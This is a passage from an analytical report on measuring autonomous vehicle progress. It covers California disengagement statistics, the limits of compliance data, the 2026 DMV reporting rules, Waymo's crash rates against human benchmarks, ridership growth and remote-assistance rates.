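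The standard version of the model, Poisson regression, assumes that disengagements occur independently, so monthly counts should vary only about as much as chance would produce. Waymo's counts had about twice the expected variance, perhaps because some months had a bad software build or difficult routes. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard errors by the square root of the ratio of observed to expected variance, which raised Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. The last column below follows from their estimates.

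| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change β | Standard error | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | 33 months, but not distinguishable from no trend |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | 10 months |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | 5 months |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | No improvement |

The estimate for Waymo corresponds to about 2% fewer disengagements per mile each month. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.052 to +0.010, which includes a doubling of miles per disengagement every 13 months, no change, and a slow deterioration. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response is to keep monitoring Waymo rather than to report progress. The data also don't show that Waymo had stopped improving, because two years and 224 events are too little to measure a trend of this size.

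The same data give a much more precise estimate of Waymo's average performance than of its trend. With the wider error, the 95% interval for the average is roughly 10,000 to 14,500 miles between disengagements.

The trends for Cruise and Pony AI are clearly negative even with the larger standard errors, though Pony AI's doubling time could be anywhere from 3 to 11 months. Zoox drove too little for its flat trend to mean much. For all four companies, the model combines every car in a fleet and doesn't account for changes in vehicles or routes. Pan and colleagues also warn that a disengagement depends on a human decision, so the count misses dangerous behaviour that no driver interrupted.

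### Why compliance data are not a benchmark

The DMV said that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. Journalists used them to compare companies anyway, and The Robot Report called Waymo's cars "hands down the most reliable" on California's roads. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the data can't support such rankings. Records that are accurate and serve a regulator's purposes may still not be a valid measure of which system is better.

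Lin and colleagues distinguish four ways in which data can fail to match a claim. Their position paper does not analyse the Californian figures, but examples of all four mismatches are easy to find in them.

A mismatch of construct occurs when a metric counts something other than the capability in question. For example, Google's first report listed 341 disengagements, of which test drivers initiated 69. Google calculated that 13 of those 69 would otherwise have led to contact with another road user or, in two cases, a traffic cone, and it blamed its own technology for 10 of the 13. Only about 4% of all disengagements therefore prevented contact, so the total could fall a long way without the car becoming less likely to hit something.

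Google's calculation shows that a company with full records can estimate the share of takeovers that prevented a collision. Google's drivers prevented contact in about one in five of their takeovers. Tesla's FSD would match the average American driver if one in 340 of its critical disengagements prevented a major collision. The two shares are not directly comparable, because most of the contacts Google's drivers prevented might have been minor and Google's system was at an early stage.

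California's reports include mileage, so they measure exposure better than a list of incidents does. In the data that Pan and colleagues used, Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, while Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements and a rate seven times as high. Tesla's report of zero disengagements in 2015 came with no mileage, so it can't be converted to a rate. The number of miles driven also limits what the reports can show about serious crashes. Lin and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show differences in such rare events. At 9 million test miles a year, all the companies in California together would need 11 years to reach 100 million.

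Disengagement rates are hard to compare when companies test in different places. Google's suburban miles are weak evidence of how its system would have handled a dense city centre, or how a rival's system would have done in Mountain View. The exemption for deployed cars makes this problem worse over time, because a successful company may use its test fleet mostly for new vehicles, new cities and unfinished software.

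The fourth mismatch concerns how the data are produced and who controls them. Companies had considerable leeway in what they reported, as TechYes observed in an article on the 2018 reports. Each company also trained its own test drivers, and telling drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble makes a company's testing safer but its figures worse. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator usually has the best records of what happened and also has an interest in the result. They would require anyone making a comparison to state in advance the capability being measured, the exposure and domain, and who had access to the data.

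Much of this argument is less convincing when one company's results are compared across years. If a company reports only half of the disengagements that a stricter reader of the rule would count each year, its miles per disengagement are always twice as high as they should be, and the error cancels out in the doubling time, just as METR's assumed speeds do. Lin and colleagues accept that monitoring data are valuable for detecting failures and improving systems.

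The reply is sound as long as the reporting, the test drivers' instructions and the operating domain stay about the same. It applies reasonably well to Cruise's trend, which covers only two years and has monthly counts that vary little more than chance would predict. It works less well for Waymo from 2014 to 2019. A tenfold rise is hard to attribute to looser reporting or easier roads alone, so the system almost certainly improved. But a twofold drift in reporting or road difficulty could change the 24-month doubling time to about 13 months, or erase most of the gain after 2016.

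Nuro, which also tests in California, drove 2,022 miles per disengagement in 2019, according to The Verge, and 2,044 in 2024. In 2025 the figure fell to 646, as the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog pointed out. Chance cannot explain the fall, because Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025 and would have had about 77 at the 2024 rate. Consumer Watchdog took the result as a poor sign for a new project involving Uber and Lucid. The software may have become worse, but new vehicles or harder routes could also have caused the fall, and the annual totals are not enough to identify the cause.

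### The rules that replaced the reports

California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a shift towards reporting system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains how the requirements depend on the permit.

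| Permit | What companies report besides collisions | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Miles, hard braking, system failures | Monthly |
| Driverless testing | Miles, hard braking, immobilizations | Monthly |
| Deployment | Miles, immobilizations (Levels 4 and 5), system failures (Level 3) | Quarterly |

Collision reporting began immediately and follows the federal format. Monthly reports on the other events began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. The company must normally forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

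An immobilization occurs when a driverless car gets stuck and needs manual intervention. A system failure counts only if a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably and a person takes over in response. The California DMV adopted this measure after the industry collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting.

The narrower definition removes much of the noise, but it may also remove useful information. If the software misjudges a cyclist's path while every component works normally, the test driver's takeover may not follow a "malfunction or degradation". Such errors of judgement are arguably the most important ones to track as a system matures.

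Hard braking is easier to define, because no driver or company has to judge whether the braking was important. Under the DMV's February 2026 version, an event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. But the measure applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, which excludes many city streets. A hard stop can also be the correct response to a child running into the road. The DMV dropped a proposal that companies explain the causes of each braking event when they apply for driverless testing permits, so outsiders will have trouble separating good emergency stops from false alarms.

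The largest improvement is that companies must now report miles and failures for deployed cars. In principle, this lets someone calculate how often a commercial driverless taxi gets stuck per mile, which the old reports did not allow.

The disengagement series ends with the reports for the year to November 2025. Waymo drove 3,346,708 test miles that year, more than in the entire two years that Pan and colleagues studied. The system failures reported under the new rules cannot be used to extend Waymo's series, because they are a narrower category than disengagements and the count would fall even if the cars drove exactly as before. The same month in two successive years cannot be compared under the new rules until the second half of 2027.

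## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo's crash record covers its commercial service, which California's disengagement reports left out. Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates. By the end of June 2026, the record covered 271.3 million driverless miles. That is enough to show that Waymo's cars injure people far less often than human drivers do in the same places, but too few miles to show the same for deaths.

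### How many miles a safety claim requires

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were safe. Their human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles of American driving in 2013.

By the constant-rate formula, a fleet with F deaths per mile has a chance of exp(−nF) of driving n miles without one. For 95% confidence, a fleet with the human death rate must have no more than a 5% chance of doing so:

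exp(−nF) = 0.05, so n = −ln 0.05 / F ≈ 3/F

At the human death rate, that comes to 275 million miles.

This mileage is the minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96, and at the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate much lower mileages for more common events.

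| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

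Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving alone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Distance has since become less of an obstacle for Waymo, whose fleet drove about 51 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, judging by the difference between its March and June totals.

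Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but people died in crashes during those miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco, at least five vehicles collided, including an empty Waymo. In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In Dallas in August 2026, another car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Waymo's figures end in June and cover five metropolitan areas that don't include Dallas, so only the other two crashes fall within them.

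Kalra and Paddock also give a version of the formula that allows for deaths. With two deaths, it requires about 578 million miles, and each further death adds roughly 130 million. Counting only deaths that Waymo caused would apparently leave none, but the human benchmark would then also have to exclude deaths that the human driver did not cause. If that halved the benchmark, the distance required without a death would double to 550 million miles.

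The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It includes rural highways, where Waymo's taxis don't operate. It counts each death once, although a fatal collision between two cars should count in both cars' records. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths and doesn't publish one.

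### Waymo's figures and its human benchmark

Injury crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. In September 2026, Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The table's rates and reductions come from Waymo's safety hub, a public web page. The approximate crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided.

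| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Crashes at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 58 | 3 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 437 | 80 |

The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on three Waymo crashes. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large. But if Waymo's count includes the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Arizona, as its definition requires, two of the three crashes were fatal, so one can't assume the same reduction for deaths.

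Waymo gets the data on its own crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, a federal rule. It counts every crash in which a driverless Waymo in traffic hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. It leaves out Waymos parked in valid spaces because police data treat parked cars as fixed objects.

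The human benchmark starts from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because its own record also counts vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's fleet with the lower figure would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

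Next, Waymo adjusts for location within each city. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, they average 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving there, the fair benchmark is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix. A fleet with 1.2 injury crashes per million miles would be 57% below the unadjusted human average and 75% below the adjusted benchmark.

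The last step corrects for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo uses the same estimate that Tesla cites, that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and divides the reported human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

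The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. If Waymo's taxis drive a larger share of their miles late at night than private cars do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than reported.

### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurers' research body IIHS, tested Waymo's claim with a different method. It left the human crash data as the police recorded them and removed from the automated cars' record any crash that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

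The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag. They removed duplicates, then incidents off public roads, incidents with the automation switched off, and incidents that were not really crashes. This left 736 reports. They read the description in each and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An airbag deployment always qualified, but a crash in which someone complained of pain and then left did not. They judged 159 of the reports (22%) to be police-reportable, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo accounted for 89 of these, including 64 in driverless operation.

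Waymo was the only company that had published its driverless mileage, about 50 million miles over the period. TechSpot reported that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, or between about 60% and 76% lower allowing for chance. The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people report, but the margin for error is wide because Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, more than three times as many as the researchers found.

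The study's analysis is independent, but it uses Waymo's mileage figures. It found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate of 82%. The two estimates account for unreported crashes differently, so their agreement is good evidence that neither result is due to how those crashes were handled.

Results by city agree less well. The table sets IIHS's figures for all police-reportable crashes beside Waymo's later figures for injuries.

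| City | IIHS, all reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 | Waymo's injury rate per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | Not included | 87% lower | 0.81 | 6.44 |

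The IIHS study's result for Austin is weak evidence because the study can have included only a handful of crashes there. Waymo began limited operation in the city in 2024 and had driven only 3.22 million driverless miles there by June 2025, according to EVMagz. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin with far fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. IIHS counted crashes with only property damage, and its researchers note that minor impacts can break driverless cars' expensive sensors, which makes small crashes more likely to qualify. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the areas where its taxis drive most, which may raise the human rate considerably in a city with a dense centre. Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its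 65% reduction in Los Angeles reflects human crash rates more than Waymo's driving.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the average human driver is too easy a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. A careful, sober driver might reasonably ask whether Waymo is safer than they are. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

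The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the careful driver's question. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is so large that even if impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all injury crashes and drove hardly any miles, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer than everyone else. For deaths, the objection further weakens already weak evidence, because removing 41% of deaths from the benchmark would raise the failure-free distance needed from 275 million miles to about 466 million.

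Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars brake automatically and protect their occupants better, regardless of who drives them. Koopman criticized Tesla for comparing its cars with older ones, and the same criticism applies to Waymo's main benchmark.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied Waymo's insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises the results. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine third-party claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. That was 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the whole driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the car accounts for little of the difference. Two injury claims are a small number, but even seven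 would have been about 65% fewer than the recent cars had. Claims reflect responsibility better than crash counts do, because people file them against the party they blame.

Critics also point out that Waymo's record comes from slow streets. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison is fair for the streets it covers but can't be extended to other roads. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Waymo drove no driverless freeway miles during the IIHS study, while freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

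This limit matters because crash rates from city streets did not reveal two recent problems with Waymo's cars. Waymo had begun to use freeways, but in late 2026 California barred its driverless cars from them, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reported that the cars had driven into work zones near San Francisco and tried to get around a police roadblock.

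Waymo's taxis often drive with nobody inside, so their crashes may injure fewer people for that reason alone. Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to people outside the car and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as crashes that injured someone, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

### Waymo's successive reports

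These comparisons show how Waymo performs relative to human drivers, but not how fast it is improving. The natural way to measure improvement is to compare the reports Waymo has published as its mileage grew. The first row comes from Jang's summary of a peer-reviewed 2024 study. The second comes from a larger peer-reviewed study, with the serious-injury figure taken from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

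| Driverless miles | Period ends | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployment | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | – | – | – | 80% fewer |
| 56.7 million | – | 85% fewer | – | – |
| 96 million | June 2025 | 91% | 79% | – |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220.6 million | March 2026 | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold. The first estimate was imprecise, since it would have involved only about five injury crashes if the benchmark was near today's level, but the later estimates are precise. Reductions in other categories have also been stable. Since 56.7 million miles, Waymo's reported reduction has gone from 92% to 93% for crashes with injured pedestrians and from 82% to 86% for those with injured cyclists, and has stayed at 82%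 for those with injured motorcyclists.

Each report includes all the miles in the earlier ones, so the average could hide recent improvement. Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026. The overall reduction stayed at 82%, so, allowing for rounding, Waymo must have had between 81% and 83% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over those new miles. Waymo added Atlanta to its figures in this period, which may have had a small effect, but there is no sign of a falling injury rate.

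Waymo went from having 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers to 95% fewer, but some of this apparent progress may be chance. Judging from the percentages, Waymo had three such crashes by December 2025 and still three by June 2026. If its crash rate had stayed the same, it would have had about a one-in-six chance of driving the additional 100 million miles without another. The count may also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and marks it "unknown" until then.

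The apparent halving of Waymo's airbag crash rate in little more than a year is unreliable, because it may come partly or entirely from a change in Waymo's benchmark or its selection of crashes. An example on Waymo's safety hub uses 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current total of about 80 implies a rate of only 0.23 over the 200 million miles since then. However, the report for 96 million miles claimed a 79% reduction compared with human drivers. Against the benchmark in the example, that would mean about 33 crashes, fewer than the 34 Waymo had already counted, so Waymo must have changed the benchmark or the selection in between.

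The injury rate can also fall only so far, because other drivers hit Waymo's cars. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 183, are rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. In most of the 88, then, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except these 88, its reduction relative to human drivers would rise only from 82% to 91%. A system could therefore improve a great deal in situations it controls without much change in its overall crash rate.

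### Has the industry's crash rate fallen?

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times. These raw counts don't show whether its driving became safer, because its mileage also grew quickly. Waymo drove about 51 million driverless miles in Los Angeles in the year to June 2026, three times as many as in all previous years combined. In 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026, the Waymo was standing still.

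In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust incident counts for miles driven across the whole American industry. They divided 537 federal incident reports in 2024 by an estimated 57 million miles, and 1,021 reports in 2025 by an estimated 187 million. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles, and they put a 91% probability on their conclusion that it fell while mileage rose. If the fall were real and continued, the rate would halve about every 15 months.

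The mileage is the first weak point. The industry's trade association publishes cumulative totals only once a year, most recently for May 2025. To estimate the total at the end of 2025, Mengesha and colleagues divided Waymo's roughly 170 million miles by its assumed share of all driverless miles. For that share, they averaged 49%, which comes from the trade association's mileage, and 68%, which is Waymo's share of crash reports. Using the 68% figure is questionable because it assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other companies' driverless cars. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles with the 49% share alone and about 7.5 with the 68% share alone.

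The larger problem is that NHTSA changed what companies must report. IIHS explains that companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, until an amendment to the Standing General Order took effect in 2025. The new threshold for property damage is closer to the one for ordinary drivers. Mengesha and colleagues do not adjust for this change, so some of the decline they found must come from incidents that companies no longer had to report.

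By a rough calculation, the amendment could explain the whole decline. Waymo notes that the reporting form changed after June 2025, which suggests that the amendment applied to about half the year. About 62% of Waymo's 2025 miles came after June because its fleet was growing. If the industry's miles followed the same pattern and its cars crashed as often as before, reports per mile would have had to fall by about 68% after June to produce the whole decline. That is possible, since IIHS judged 78% of the earlier reports too minor for a human driver to report, but the true effect was probably smaller because companies still report more thoroughly than the public does.

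Companies had to report injury crashes both before and after the amendment, so these crashes can be used to check the drop in Mengesha and colleagues' incident rate from 9.4 to 5.4. If Waymo's injury rate had been 80% below the benchmark until the end of 2024, as in the first peer-reviewed study, and had then fallen in 2025 by the same proportion as the incident rate, its cumulative reduction would have reached about 86% by December 2025. Waymo reported 82%. The comparison is approximate because Waymo's benchmark changed, but it suggests that much of the drop in the incident rate came from the reporting rules and the mileage estimates, and that injuries per mile fell far more slowly, if at all.

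## Growth of driverless taxi services and the human help behind them

Waymo has a much better crash record than human drivers, but that record shows hardly any trend. Its service has grown quickly, from a reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, a doubling about every 6.6 months. But Waymo still reported about 500,000 in September 2026, even though it had expanded from 10 cities to about 15.

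Waymo's ride counts don't directly measure how well its cars drive. They rose tenfold in 22 months and then appeared flat for half a year. More detailed figures suggest that growth slowed but didn't stop, and that much of the slowdown had little to do with driving ability.

### Rides and miles

Waymo rounds its weekly ride totals and chooses when to publish them. More exact figures come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services in the state and requires quarterly reports from driverless taxi companies. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was a state record and 50% more than a year earlier. September rides had nearly tripled the year before, judging by the monthly figures on Platform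 Aeronaut, a website that compiles the CPUC reports. The doubling time for Waymo's California rides therefore lengthened from about 8 months to about 20.

These figures also cast doubt on the apparent plateau in national ridership. California accounted for about 308,000 rides a week in March and 357,000 in September. If the national total was exactly 500,000 in both months, rides in the rest of the country would have fallen from 192,000 a week to 143,000 while Waymo was starting service in new cities there. The 500,000 figure was probably a rounded minimum that Waymo had not updated.

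Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, got a much higher total by assuming that the San Francisco Bay Area alone had 1.4 million rides a month. But Waymo reported roughly that many for all of California in the spring. About 55% of the cars in Herger's fleet figures are in California. If the cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo gave about 2.8 million rides in September, or 650,000 a week. The true number is probably lower, because new services tend to start slowly. Even if weekly rides grew from 500,000 to 650,000 in six months, they would take about 16 months to double at that rate.

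Driverless miles levelled off too, at least in Waymo's older markets. The table's last column shows the differences between the cumulative totals in Waymo's safety reports. The September 2025 total of 127 million miles comes from Safe Self Drive's *The AV Monthly Supercut*.

| Quarter | Rides in California | Miles in California | Share of those miles without a passenger | Miles in Waymo's safety reports |
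|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 2.68 million | 17.0 million | 44% | About 31 million |
| October–December 2025 | 3.75 million | 24.7 million | 44% | About 44 million |
| January–March 2026 | 3.91 million | 26.4 million | 43% | 49.9 million |
| April–June 2026 | 4.22 million | 28.1 million | 41% | 50.7 million |
| July–September 2026 | 4.08 million | 33.3 million | 48% | – |

Miles in the safety reports grew by about 40% in late 2025 but by less than 2% between the first and second quarters of 2026. These reports cover only five metropolitan areas, so they leave out newer markets such as Miami and Nashville and understate Waymo's growth.

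In California, miles rose by 18% in the third quarter while rides fell by 3%, because Waymo's cars drove much further without passengers. Abdelhalim (2026) explains in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles* that the CPUC reports separate the miles a car drives while waiting for a request or repositioning, on the way to a pick-up, and with a passenger on board. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new territory, or that its cars may have been badly distributed after a pause in freeway driving. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

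The apparent growth of a service therefore depends heavily on the measure used. In the same quarter, Waymo's rides in California fell by 3%, while its passenger miles there rose by 5% and its total miles by 18%. Total miles are the right denominator for crash rates, since an empty car can still hit someone, but they are a poor guide to how many people use the service.

### What else limits growth

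Demand can change for reasons unrelated to the software. Waymo's rides in California fell by a third between May and June 2025, and Hubbard cites an analysis that attributes the weak summer to protests in Los Angeles. In 2026, rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then rose 24% in September. The dip coincided with a pause in freeway driving, which Waymo had stopped in the spring and began to resume at the end of July. A separate pause followed California's ban later in the year.

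Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in February 2026 to at least 3,800 at the start of September. Its newer taxi is built on a vehicle from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, so American tariffs on Chinese cars can make expanding the fleet more expensive.

Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million ride requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, so cars were not obviously scarce. But that percentage leaves out people who saw the price or the waiting time and never requested a ride. A company with too few cars can raise its fares until requests match supply, and still fulfil a high percentage of them.

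In June 2026, Waymo introduced a $29.99-a-month subscription for frequent riders (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Subscribers get priority matching, which is worth paying for only if cars are sometimes hard to get, and loyalty credits, which encourage them to ride more often. The offer therefore suggests that Waymo had too few cars at some times and spare capacity at others.

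Waiting for a permit can delay a driverless taxi service's expansion for months, and approval can then open a large area at once. On 14 August, the CPUC approved a request Waymo had filed on 28 January, allowing it to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (CPUC, 2026). The area in Waymo's Californian reports then grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Hubbard treats the larger area as a statement of intent, because Waymo said it would expand gradually and the CPUC redacts the number of trips in each tract.

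City counts have a similar weakness, because they give large and small services equal weight. On 1 September, the San Francisco region had more than 1,200 cars in an area of over 330 square miles, while Tampa had a few dozen cars in 50 square miles, according to Herger. The total is also uncertain, since the same page gives 13 metropolitan areas in its text, lists 14 in its table and reaches 15 cities by counting San José separately.

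Waymo can also afford to expand long before it makes a profit. It raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Other Bets, the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo, had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter and an operating loss of $2.05 billion. That is a loss of $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). The division's revenue rose by only 8% in a year, while Waymo's rides in California rose by 53%. But the division also sells internet access, so these figures don't show whether Waymo's fares fell.

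### What remote helpers do

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* explains that remote assistants answer specific requests from the driving system and do not watch the cars continuously. The system can use or reject their advice. According to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*, a remote assistant can suggest a path or ask the car to use a certain lane, but does not drive it.

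Waymo makes one exception, for a team in the United States that responds to crashes and safety incidents. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only this team could move a stopped car, and Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* gives the speed as 2 miles per hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla lets its helpers take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

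In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, and about half of the helpers were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argued that this ratio proves the system handles the vast majority of situations without human input.

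With one helper for every 43 cars, the helpers cannot be secretly driving them, but requests for help could still be frequent. Waymo drove about 554,000 miles a day in the first quarter of 2026. If each request took one minute to answer, 70 helpers working around the clock could answer about 100,000 a day, or one for every 5.5 miles driven.

That limit is close to the rate at Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, which said in November 2023 that its cars needed remote help every four to five miles. Cruise had already taken its cars off the road after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and General Motors later closed the service.

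All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene. However, Waymo's reports to the CPUC include some of this data. In the third quarter of 2026, remote helpers assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or once every 206 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter.

This figure probably leaves out most requests. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If Waymo used that definition, a request that a helper answered in ten seconds would not count. Some of the stops may also have needed no help. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that it cannot be certain whether a car needed help without an expert review of each stop, and Particle News reports that Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before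 anyone responds.

The total is about four stops per 100 rides, but many of the stops presumably involved empty cars. If stops are equally likely per mile whether the car is empty or occupied, a passenger on an average ride of 4.25 miles has about a 2% chance of experiencing one.

### Why remote help hides failures

Suppose a test car stops at a junction because it can't tell whether the traffic lights are working. If a safety driver takes the wheel, that is a disengagement, which the company had to report to California's DMV until 2026. If the car is driverless, a remote helper can confirm that the way is clear, and the car then continues by itself. The software had the same difficulty, but no failure would have been recorded, because the system kept control throughout and there was no crash.

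According to Waymo's figures, its test cars averaged about 12,000 miles between disengagements in 2017–2019. In 2026, its taxis stopped for remote help about 60 times as often per mile as the test cars had disengaged. This doesn't mean that the system has become worse, because the measures differ and today's taxis drive in more places. A test car could also stop, wait and continue without its driver taking over.

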